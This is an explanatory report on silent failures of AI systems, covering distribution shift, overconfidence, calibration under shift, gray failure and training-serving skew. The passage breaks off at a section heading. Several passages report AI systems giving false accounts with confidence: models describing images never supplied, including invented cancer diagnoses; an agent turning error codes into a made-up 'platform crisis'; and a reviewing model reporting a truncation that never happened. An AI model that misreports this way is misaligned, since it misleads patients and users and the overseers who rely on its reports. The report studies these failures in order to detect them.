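# Silent harmful failures of AI systems in unfamiliar conditions, and how to detect them

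## What is a silent failure?

A silent failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes a harmful or wrong action and no signal reaches anyone who can act on it in time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical system that controls a power grid. The system detects, with high confidence, a shortage that does not exist, and it overloads the grid by sending more power. Nothing in the system triggers an alarm, because it estimates that the extra power is urgently needed and that an overload is unlikely.

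A failure is silent if the system does harm, or at least does the wrong thing, and no usable signal reaches a person or mechanism that could still stop it or limit the damage. A failure can therefore be silent even if it triggers an alert. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system by the engineer who runs it, counted every failure in which some component had registered the error but no person was told about it in a form they could use. In one of these cases, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The real cause was an exhausted free quota at a backup model provider. The original reply included this information, but three layers of software dropped it, so the owner received an alert and could do nothing with it.

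A failure can also be silent because it is discovered too late to help the person affected. Amodei and colleagues mention a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody sends the case to a human for inspection. If an audit finds the mistake a year later, the failure was still silent for the patient.

### Training conditions and conditions of use

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from examples. The *training distribution*, p0, is the range and frequency of those examples. The *deployment distribution*, p\*, is the range and frequency of cases the model meets in use. For a speech recognizer, p0 might consist of clean recordings and p\* of calls from busy streets. Any difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reports first-hand observations that a recognizer trained on clean speech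 does very badly on noisy speech and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcripts.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs x changes, so p0(x) ≠ p\*(x), but the right answer y for a given input stays the same, so p0(y|x) = p\*(y|x). For example, street noise brings new kinds of recording but doesn't change the correct transcript of any one recording. In *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, after a shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, the correct reply to a request on day 45 changes from yes to no, even though the request is identical.

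Covariate shift is the more convenient assumption because the old labeled examples stay valid. Developers can re-weight each one by the ratio p\*(x)/p0(x) to estimate how the model will perform in deployment. However, the estimate varies widely when the two distributions are far apart, and developers cannot test the assumption without correct labels from deployment.

An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that was absent or very rare in training. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet, meets one in an office, and tries to wash it with soap. A *representation mismatch* occurs when the same fact, however ordinary, is encoded one way in training and another in deployment. For example, a model that learned dates as day/month reads 04/05 as the fourth of May in a database where it stands for the fifth of April. *Towards a Science of AI Agent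 Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists changed date formats, reordered data fields and renamed parameters among the changes that a deployed system should tolerate.

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands or calling tools over many steps. For example, an airline's agent might look up a booking, change the flight and issue a refund.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on the distribution as well as the model, so developers who measure good calibration on p0 learn little about calibration on p\*. The confidence figures look the same whether or not the model is well calibrated there.

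### Four places an alarm could come from

The first candidate for detecting failures is the model's own confidence. A grid controller with low confidence in its reading could hand the decision to an operator. But a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns against using raw output scores for this purpose.

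A separate program can also check the inputs by comparing them with the training data and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. It would probably catch demand readings ten times higher than any in p0, but a date with day and month swapped would pass because it is still an ordinary date.

Software health checks, the monitoring that engineers know best, can also miss silent failures. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), monitors in classical software use a set of rules to detect transient hardware errors, crashes and departures from the system's intended operating conditions. Predicting that a model is about to miss an object, or report one that is not there, is a different task. The imagined controller can overload the grid while every process is running and every command is valid.

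The last source is feedback on outcomes, such as a laboratory result, a customer's complaint or a blackout. It is the least likely of the four to be misleading, but the slowest to arrive. Amodei and colleagues note that developers tend to have plenty of labeled data during training and little or none once the system is in use. For the power grid, the feedback that would correct the system is the overload itself. Later sections examine why each of the four sources gives no warning.

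*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines silent failure formally. M is the set of measurements operators have in place, and s is a state in which the system is failing. The function δ(s, M) equals 1 if at least one measurement is outside its normal range in that state, and 0 if none is. A failure is silent when δ = 0, because operators can't distinguish it from normal operation using those measurements. Silence therefore depends on the measurements as much as on the failure, and the same failure is no longer silent once operators add a measurement that detects it.

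Bajaj calls the blindness *incidental* when a suitable check was possible but nobody had installed it, and *structural* when nothing computed from the available signals could have revealed the failure. Air Canada's chatbot looks like an incidental case. It told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist, and no component compared its answers with the airline's policies. The two categories are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used training library that corrupted the training calculations while the usual curves looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification, a check that anyone could have made earlier.

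Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, 53% were silent. This is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because a single independent researcher assembled the sample, one of the failure categories counts as silent by definition, and the list cannot include failures that nobody has discovered.

### Crashes, announced errors and functional insufficiencies

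People notice a crash because the service stops. An announced error leaves the system running but comes with a message, such as that a payment did not go through or a file does not exist. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004), a reference vocabulary for computer engineers, separates *signaled* failures, in which a mechanism inside the system detects a loss of function and warns the user, from *unsignaled* ones. The detecting mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss.

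In that literature, "silent failure" means that a system delivers no output at all. Engineers design some components to fail this way because erratic output would do more damage. This report instead uses the term for unsignaled failures in the 2004 vocabulary, in which the system keeps producing output but the output is wrong.

Ordinary fault diagnosis looks for broken parts, but silent failures often occur when no part is broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard for car makers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that come from *functional insufficiencies*: either the specification left something out, or a part works as designed but performs too poorly for the situation. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents an analysis method for automated driving, gives the example of an object detector that misses too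 many obstacles. The weakness does no harm until a *triggering condition*, a combination of circumstances on the road such as low sun behind a pedestrian, activates it and the detector produces a dangerously wrong output.

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics and software. It assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it (ISO, 2022). A diagnostic routine based on the same assumption would compare the obstacle detector with its design, find no departure and report no fault. ISO adds that causes such as failure to perceive the surroundings correctly are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

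A functional insufficiency is a cause of danger, whereas a silent failure is an event that nobody in a position to help finds out about in time. Either can occur without the other. If an insufficiency makes a car drift and an attentive driver steers it back, for example, the failure is not silent. The ISO standard gives an example in which both occur. A car has a highway assistant that needs human supervision and a camera that monitors whether the driver is paying attention. The assistant steers wrongly in one set of conditions, and the camera fails to detect an inattentive driver in another. Harm requires both sets of conditions at once and a driver who is not looking. The car then steers wrongly without the driver noticing or an alarm sounding, even though every part is working as designed. Driverless cars have no such supervisor on board, which is partly why the 2023 crash of a Cruise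 robotaxi in San Francisco, discussed in a later section, is instructive.

### Gray failure and differential observability

Engineers of large computing services faced a version of this problem before AI made it pressing. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that most involved subtle faults in components that were still running. Cloud systems typically detect failures with a heartbeat, a short message that each component sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part of a program that handles requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats still works, the failure detector reports the program as healthy while customers get no service.

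Huang and colleagues gave the name *differential observability* to what happens when a system's user experiences a problem that the detector responsible for repair does not register. They define gray failure by this property and describe four possible cases.

| | Users find the system healthy | Users find the system failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports health** | No failure, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure; repair does not start |
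| **Detector reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other open failure; repair starts |

In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software) had severe network problems. The remote management system still classed them as healthy, because it received their heartbeats (regular signals that a machine is running) by an internal route that did not use the external network. Recovery did not begin until a customer complained.

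Silent failures of AI systems closely resemble gray failures in the cloud. A dashboard that shows response times and error codes corresponds to the heartbeat, and the patient or passenger corresponds to the cloud customer. But two differences make the AI failures harder to detect. First, gray failure, as Huang and colleagues define it, requires at least one user to observe the problem, and a patient usually cannot tell that a diagnosis is wrong. If the hospital doesn't notice the mistake either, it would be classed as no failure, in the table's top left cell. Second, gray failures in the cloud tend to grow until the system goes down and even a crude detector registers it, as happens when a program slowly uses up a machine's memory. A model that misreads a new kind of input may never bring the system down, and can go on misreading that input for as long as it runs.

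Wu extends the idea to agents. When an error message leaks into a language model's input, the model may turn it into fluent but false content. In Wu's system, the model turned stored error codes into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the owner received as a routine digest. Wu calls this failing *plausibly*. Unlike a gray failure, in which the detector gets no signal, this kind of failure gives the human a false signal.

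Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents with a silent phase, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. This shows that a system can pass thousands of checks while a failure goes undetected for weeks. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. Wu's collection excludes failures that the tests caught, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about the value of tests in general.

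### The problem as Amodei and colleagues stated it

Amodei and colleagues wanted a model trained on p0 and run on p\* to often perform well, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human for help. The second requirement addresses silent failure. Developers cannot foresee every condition of use, but if a system's confidence dropped whenever its accuracy did, that drop would signal its failures. Somebody would still have to decide how to respond, and the paper acknowledges that asking a human may not be possible in time-critical situations.

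They also described the problem as one of contracts. Most machine-learning systems are implicitly guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test data have the same distribution, which is hard to check and rare in practice.

Ten years on, progress toward the two demands is uneven. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on the 165 general-assistant tasks of GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Most models performed about as well when the experimenters changed data formats and naming conventions. This is encouraging for the first demand, although such changes are only a small part of what agents encounter in practice. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still lowered many models' performance.

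For the second demand, the experimenters asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They grouped the tasks by stated confidence and computed the calibration error Σ (n_b/N)·|ȳ_b − c̄_b|, where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N the total, ȳ_b the share of successes and c̄_b the mean confidence. Recent models have improved noticeably on this measure. The experimenters also measured *discrimination*, the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

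For an alarm, discrimination (telling failures from successes) matters more than calibration. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it failed. Neither benchmark deliberately tests agents in conditions unlike their training, where Amodei and colleagues most wanted the warning to work.

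A second model could monitor the first and warn of failures, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cautions against relying on this. A safety check that uses machine learning, such as a vision system's judgment that the route ahead is clear, may itself fail "silently and unpredictably" when real-world data differ enough from its training data. If the check learned from much the same data as the system it monitors, the two may well fail in the same conditions. Wu's assistant later acquired such a check, a language model that reviewed the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication. But it also had a file-path bug, and because it saw only a sample of the output, it reported a truncation that had never happened.

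## Why are models confident about inputs unlike their training data?

A classifier's confidence comes from comparing its possible answers with one another. For an input x, the network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

Developers usually treat the largest p_k as the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the scores 2, 0 and 0. The softmax turns these into a 79% probability of "cat". Scores of 102, 100 and 100, or of −98, −100 and −100, also give 79%, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if all three scores are very low because the photograph shows a truck, the softmax discards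 that information. The 79% means that "cat" fits better than "dog" or "horse", which is a sensible probability only if the picture must show one of the three.

Training does not correct this. The usual loss is the average of −log p_y over the training examples, where y is the right answer, and it falls as the right answer gets more probability. Every training example belongs to one of the classes, so the loss is never computed on a truck and does not constrain the scores for inputs far from p0.

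### Confidence far from the data

For one large family of networks, behavior far from the training data can be derived mathematically. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score it outputs is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input values.

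Multiplying an input x by a growing factor a moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of a the line stays in one of them. Each score then changes at a constant rate as a grows. Unless two classes tie exactly for the highest rate, the gap between the leading score and every other score grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1.

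Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits along one direction is 0.3a + 0.1. The softmax then gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(0.3a + 0.1))). At a = 1 the gap is 0.4 and the confidence is about 0.60. At a = 10 the gap is 3.1 and the confidence is about 0.96. At a = 100 the gap is 30.1 and the confidence is within one part in ten trillion of 1. The confidence rises because the input has moved further from everything in the training set, even though it looks no more like the winning class.

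Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only slows the rise in confidence. With a divisor of 3, the confidence at a = 100 is still above 0.9999. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since these inputs have high confidence. Changing the network itself can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original classes far from the data.

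The theorem is limited in practice because it requires inputs that can grow without bound, whereas a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1. It also doesn't cover the attention layers of today's language models, which are not piecewise linear. Most importantly, it doesn't apply to realistic inputs close to the training data, such as a pedestrian in an unusual coat, which make up most of what a deployed system receives.

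For realistic inputs, the evidence comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, for which every available answer is wrong. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, which a detector using that threshold would therefore miss.

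The experimenters then trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images. Average confidence on the house numbers dropped to 0.26. The remedy failed on CIFAR-100, where average confidence stayed at 0.76. Its photographs show different kinds of objects from the training images but look much more like them than the house numbers do.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

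When inputs differ only slightly from the training data, a model's high confidence often comes from a feature that predicted the right answer in training but no longer does. Networks tend to learn the easiest features that are enough to classify the training examples correctly. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) gives the background and texture of an image as typical cases. Researchers call this tendency *shortcut learning*, after work such as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which investigated it across several fields.

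If 98% of the pasture photographs in a training set show cows, a classifier that relies on the grass can label them "cow" with 98% confidence and be right 98% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on p0. It will also label a dog on a pasture "cow" with 98% confidence. Its confidence is based on how well grass predicted cows in training, and it doesn't fall when grass is no longer predictive.

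An ordinary test will not expose the problem if the test images come from the same source as the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from p0 but behave differently elsewhere. If grass and body shape point to the same answer in 99% of cases, a model that uses grass and a model that uses shape can differ by at most one percentage point in test accuracy. A larger test set from p0 would measure that difference more precisely but would not increase it. A few photographs of cows on beaches would distinguish the two models, but only if someone thought to include them in the test.

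### Calibration under shift, 2017 to 2026

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured calibration on familiar data and found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. The paper's simple remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by one number before the softmax. Developers choose that number to make the probabilities match the outcomes as well as possible on held-out examples. This worked surprisingly well on most datasets, but the held-out examples come from p0.

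*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models that are well calibrated on familiar data stay that way on unfamiliar data. Images were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as distortion increased. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low for mild distortions, but the error rose sharply for strong ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Digit classifiers using most of the methods still made confident predictions when given an entirely different set of images.

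Newer image models behave differently from older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and on 97 altered versions of it. The recent networks were underconfident on familiar images. On a freshly collected version of the test set, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The change in data raised confidence relative to accuracy in nearly all the networks, but the recent ones improved because their initial underconfidence partly offset the increase.

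Correcting the underconfidence therefore removes a safety margin. Temperature scaling cut one recent network's calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but under the two strongest levels of distortion it left another's error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction. The pattern for web photographs also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where models with the older convolutional design were better calibrated than those with the newer transformer design, regardless of the model's generation.

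Two large studies disagree about whether pretraining improves calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts, including new hospital scanners and tissue-staining methods. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data further improved calibration under shift, but such gains often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

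*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two datasets where every network received the same color images, calibration error in clear conditions was about 0.02 both for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under thick cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. At the heaviest cloud setting, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have let nearly all answers through.

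Lehmann and colleagues trace this confidence to the networks' internal representations. Cloud changed the representations of the satellite-specialist networks less than those of the general networks, although both lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The last layer, which assigns the confidence, probably received a representation that still resembled a clear scene's. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the damage. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

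Differences between the two studies could explain some of their disagreement. Roschewitz and colleagues retrained the foundation models for each task, while Lehmann and colleagues kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small final component. Simulated cloud can also hide the evidence completely, which a new scanner rarely does. The results suggest that pretraining helps in some settings, but they give no reason to rely on a model's confidence in settings where nobody has tested it.

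### Why language models guess

Unlike the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, a language model can always answer "I don't know", so the softmax cannot fully explain why it states falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation, with one part for each stage of training. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

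The first stage of training, pretraining, fits a model to the distribution of a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer them if they appear too rarely. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. They also derive an estimate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no mistakes.

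Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but often doesn't. The paper's explanation is that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is q, a guess earns q points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined score answers this way.

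The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability q of being correct then has an expected score of q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct then loses 6 points on average, whereas it gains 0.3 points on average under ordinary scoring.

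Under ordinary scoring, the best policy is to always answer, whether the chance of being right is 0.9 or 0.05. Optimizing a model for such tests therefore doesn't train it to reply differently when an unfamiliar question makes it less likely to be right. The paper also lists unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of errors. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models may get this wrong because versions of the question with equal weights are rare in training data.

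The mathematics of the scoring argument is simple and hard to dispute. The claim that models keep guessing because developers pursue benchmark scores is empirical, and the paper supports it with a survey of benchmarks but no controlled experiment. There are also rival explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring argument alongside a proof that every language model must make false statements on some inputs, and evidence that human raters, whose judgments guide later training, prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues reply that such errors are not inevitable, because a program could avoid them by using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else. That program would be of little use, but it shows that a system need not make confident errors when it reaches the limit of its knowledge.

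### Questions about images that are not there

A particularly clear test is to ask a model about an image without providing the image. The model should report that the image is missing, so the experimenter knows, without checking any facts, that a confident description is unfounded. Images also go missing in ordinary use when an upload fails.

OpenAI ran such a test by removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its August 2025 launch announcement for GPT-5 reported that o3, an earlier model, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the accompanying safety document, gives the same rates, rounded to the nearest percent. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much higher rates for two successors.

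| Model (reasoning version) | Published | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 86.7% (formats not separated) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9% (formats not separated) | |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 88.8% | 54% |

The rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a different way of counting. In August OpenAI counted responses that a grader classed as deceptive, and in December it described the measure as whether the model attempted an answer. A change in counting can't explain the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because both figures come from the same table. OpenAI attributes that rise partly to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room for reporting that the image is missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient, so the instructions cannot be the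 whole cause. Between the same two models, deception in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A developer who watched only that overall figure would have concluded that the newer model was more honest and missed the rise in answers about missing images.

During GPT-5's training, OpenAI removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. Its low rate on the missing-image test therefore supports the view that incentives matter, but the training had also made missing images part of the training distribution. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions, GPT-5 abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The model had improved far more on the missing-image test than on missing information in general.

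Models from several companies have this problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without providing the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind commonly used in evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The paper calls such a description a *mirage*.

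In medicine, the invented findings tend to be diseases. The experimenters asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of them. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer warning.

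Mirages also weaken the tests that are supposed to detect them. Across six benchmarks of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore score well on such a benchmark without ever using the image, which is an extreme form of underspecification.

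*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), from October, derives this result from the training objective. If the wording of a question largely predicts its answer, a model that ignores the image can reach almost the lowest possible loss, and more data from the same distribution will not distinguish it from a model that uses the image. Across ten domains, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. At least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions, although a lucky guess is more likely with five models than with one.

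When a model does receive an image, its answer alone does not show whether it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. It also tests whether the model's internal activity distinguishes answers that depend on the image from those that do not.

Missing information can be less obvious than a missing picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model asks for much less context on health questions than GPT-5.2 did, and lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. The model's score on the part of the health benchmark that measures this behavior still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, because it did better in other respects.

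### Are larger models better calibrated?

There is good evidence that, on some tasks, the problem will shrink as models grow. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger language models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These formats are the closest to the softmax's assumption that one of the listed answers is always right.

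Good calibration does not always require a large model, however. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether the total probability a model gives to different wordings of an answer matches how often that answer is correct. Models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated at almost any size, even below a billion parameters. Training on human preferences made calibration significantly worse, as did step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. Large commercial models normally undergo this training and often reason step by step. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were also well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward, according to OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues.

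The confidence a model states in words is even less responsive. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration improved with model size because accuracy rose toward that fixed level. The correction needed also depended heavily on the task. One seven-billion-parameter model needed almost none on school science questions, but its scores had to be divided by about nine on questions built around common misconceptions. For text that models generate freely, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that miscalibration shrinks very slowly with scale. At the rate it reports, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

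If calibration improves only because accuracy rises to meet a fixed confidence, it should worsen again on unfamiliar inputs, where accuracy falls. This is an inference from small models on familiar kinds of tests, and the largest models may behave differently. The direct evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed. The recent image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested held up better on altered web photographs. But when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their networks, calibration under medium and strong distortion did not improve. In the missing-image tests by Asadi and colleagues, the newest versions of one model invented images more often than older versions did.

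## How can ordinary data reach a model in a form it was not trained on?

The training data of a hospital's risk model probably include many patients with four earlier admissions. But the model receives only numbers that other software computes from a patient's record. If the live software computes them differently from the software that prepared the training data, an ordinary patient's data reach the model in an unfamiliar form. This representation mismatch can cause errors even in a model that performs well on unusual patients.

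### From a raw event to the model's input

A record system stores raw events, such as a patient's arrival at an emergency department. Later, a *training pipeline* reads many stored events at once and turns each one into a row of numbers, called *features*, paired with the known outcome. The model learns from these rows. Once the model is in use, a *live pipeline* computes the features for each new event as it happens and passes them to the model.

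A model learns to predict outcomes from features computed by a training pipeline, but in use it receives features computed by a live pipeline. Developers assume that both pipelines compute the same features for the same event. Where they don't, the prediction can be wrong even if the model predicts well from the training pipeline's features, exactly as the developers wanted, and such events are as common as they were during training.

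The training and live pipelines usually come from different people working in different environments. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, explains that training normally happens in notebooks or large data stores, while the live model runs inside production services. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide for engineers, says the two jobs also need different code, because a training job can combine whole tables in one operation, while a live service must look up data separately for each request. If the teams also use different programming languages, they can share almost no code.

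Engineers call the result *training-serving skew*. Zinkevich uses the term for any difference between a model's performance in training and in live use, and lists three causes: the pipelines handle data differently, the data change between training and use, or the model's own outputs influence the data it later receives. Representation mismatch belongs mainly under the first cause, but it can also come from the second, as when a supplier changes how it formats its data. Google's current course for developers distinguishes *feature skew*, a difference in the code that computes features, from *schema skew*, a change in the format or distribution of live data while the model continues to train on old data.

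### Common kinds of mismatch

The simplest case is a difference in units. Suppose a model that recommends drug doses was trained on weights in kilograms, and a new clinic sends weights in pounds. An input of 73 used to mean an adult and may now mean a ten-year-old child. A range check would pass it, because 73 is a normal weight in either unit. The right dose for an input of 73 has changed, so for the model this is a concept shift, even though nothing about medicine or the patients has changed. Re-weighting the old training examples, which can correct for covariate shift, would not help.

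Missing values cause trouble because pipelines record them in many ways, including a blank, 0, −1 and 999. Some models cannot accept blanks, so engineers fill them with a default value. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines*, a paper from Amazon, warns that a poorly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. For example, if the training pipeline replaces a missing blood-pressure reading with the average but the live pipeline replaces it with 0, the model receives a blood pressure of 0 for any patient who wasn't measured.

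Many models receive categories as numbers. A training pipeline might number three hospital departments alphabetically, with cardiology as 0, neurology as 1 and oncology as 2. If the hospital later opens a dermatology department and the live pipeline numbers the new list alphabetically, neurology becomes 2, the code the model learned for oncology. Only the code 3 is new, and the pipeline assigns all four codes consistently.

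*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at Google in which a product used machine learning to decide how to collect customer feedback within apps. One text feature was in lower case in the live data but in camel case (as in "camelCase") in the training data, because separate code produced the two. A program that compares text exactly treats the two spellings as different categories, so what the model had learned about one did not carry over to the other. The team added a step that converted the training data to lower case, and the model's quality measurably improved.

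Counts that change over time, such as an article's number of comments, are harder to keep consistent because they depend on when the pipeline reads them. Zinkevich warns that a table of such counts may change between training and live use, so the model can make different predictions for the same document. Suppose an article had 40 comments when a reader clicked on it and 900 when the training job read the table a week later. The model then learns to associate 900 comments with clicks, but in live use it makes predictions when articles still have only 40.

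Most pipelines also rescale numbers, typically by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the average age in the training data is 50, with a standard deviation of 20, so that an age of 60 becomes 0.5. If the live pipeline skips this step, the model receives 60 instead of 0.5, and its scores will probably be extreme enough for somebody to notice. A less obvious error is to recalculate the average and standard deviation from live data. At a hospital where the average age is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, an age of 60 becomes −1. The rescaled ages there have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in training, so comparing those two statistics cannot reveal the error.

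A color image usually stores three numbers for each pixel, and most software orders them red, green, blue. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, orders them blue, green, red by default. If developers train a model with one order and deploy it with the other, a red stop sign reaches the model as a blue one. Gray objects look the same in both orders, so the model may still work well on roads and buildings and fail mostly where color matters.

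Grayscale images can arrive inverted. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows the lowest pixel value to mean either black or white and includes a label to specify which. Software that ignores the label can turn an X-ray into its negative, with dark bones on a light background. In an ordinary 8-bit image, inversion changes each pixel value v to 255 − v, so every value stays between 0 and 255. The average brightness barely changes if it was already near the middle of that range.

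### Mismatches that exist at launch

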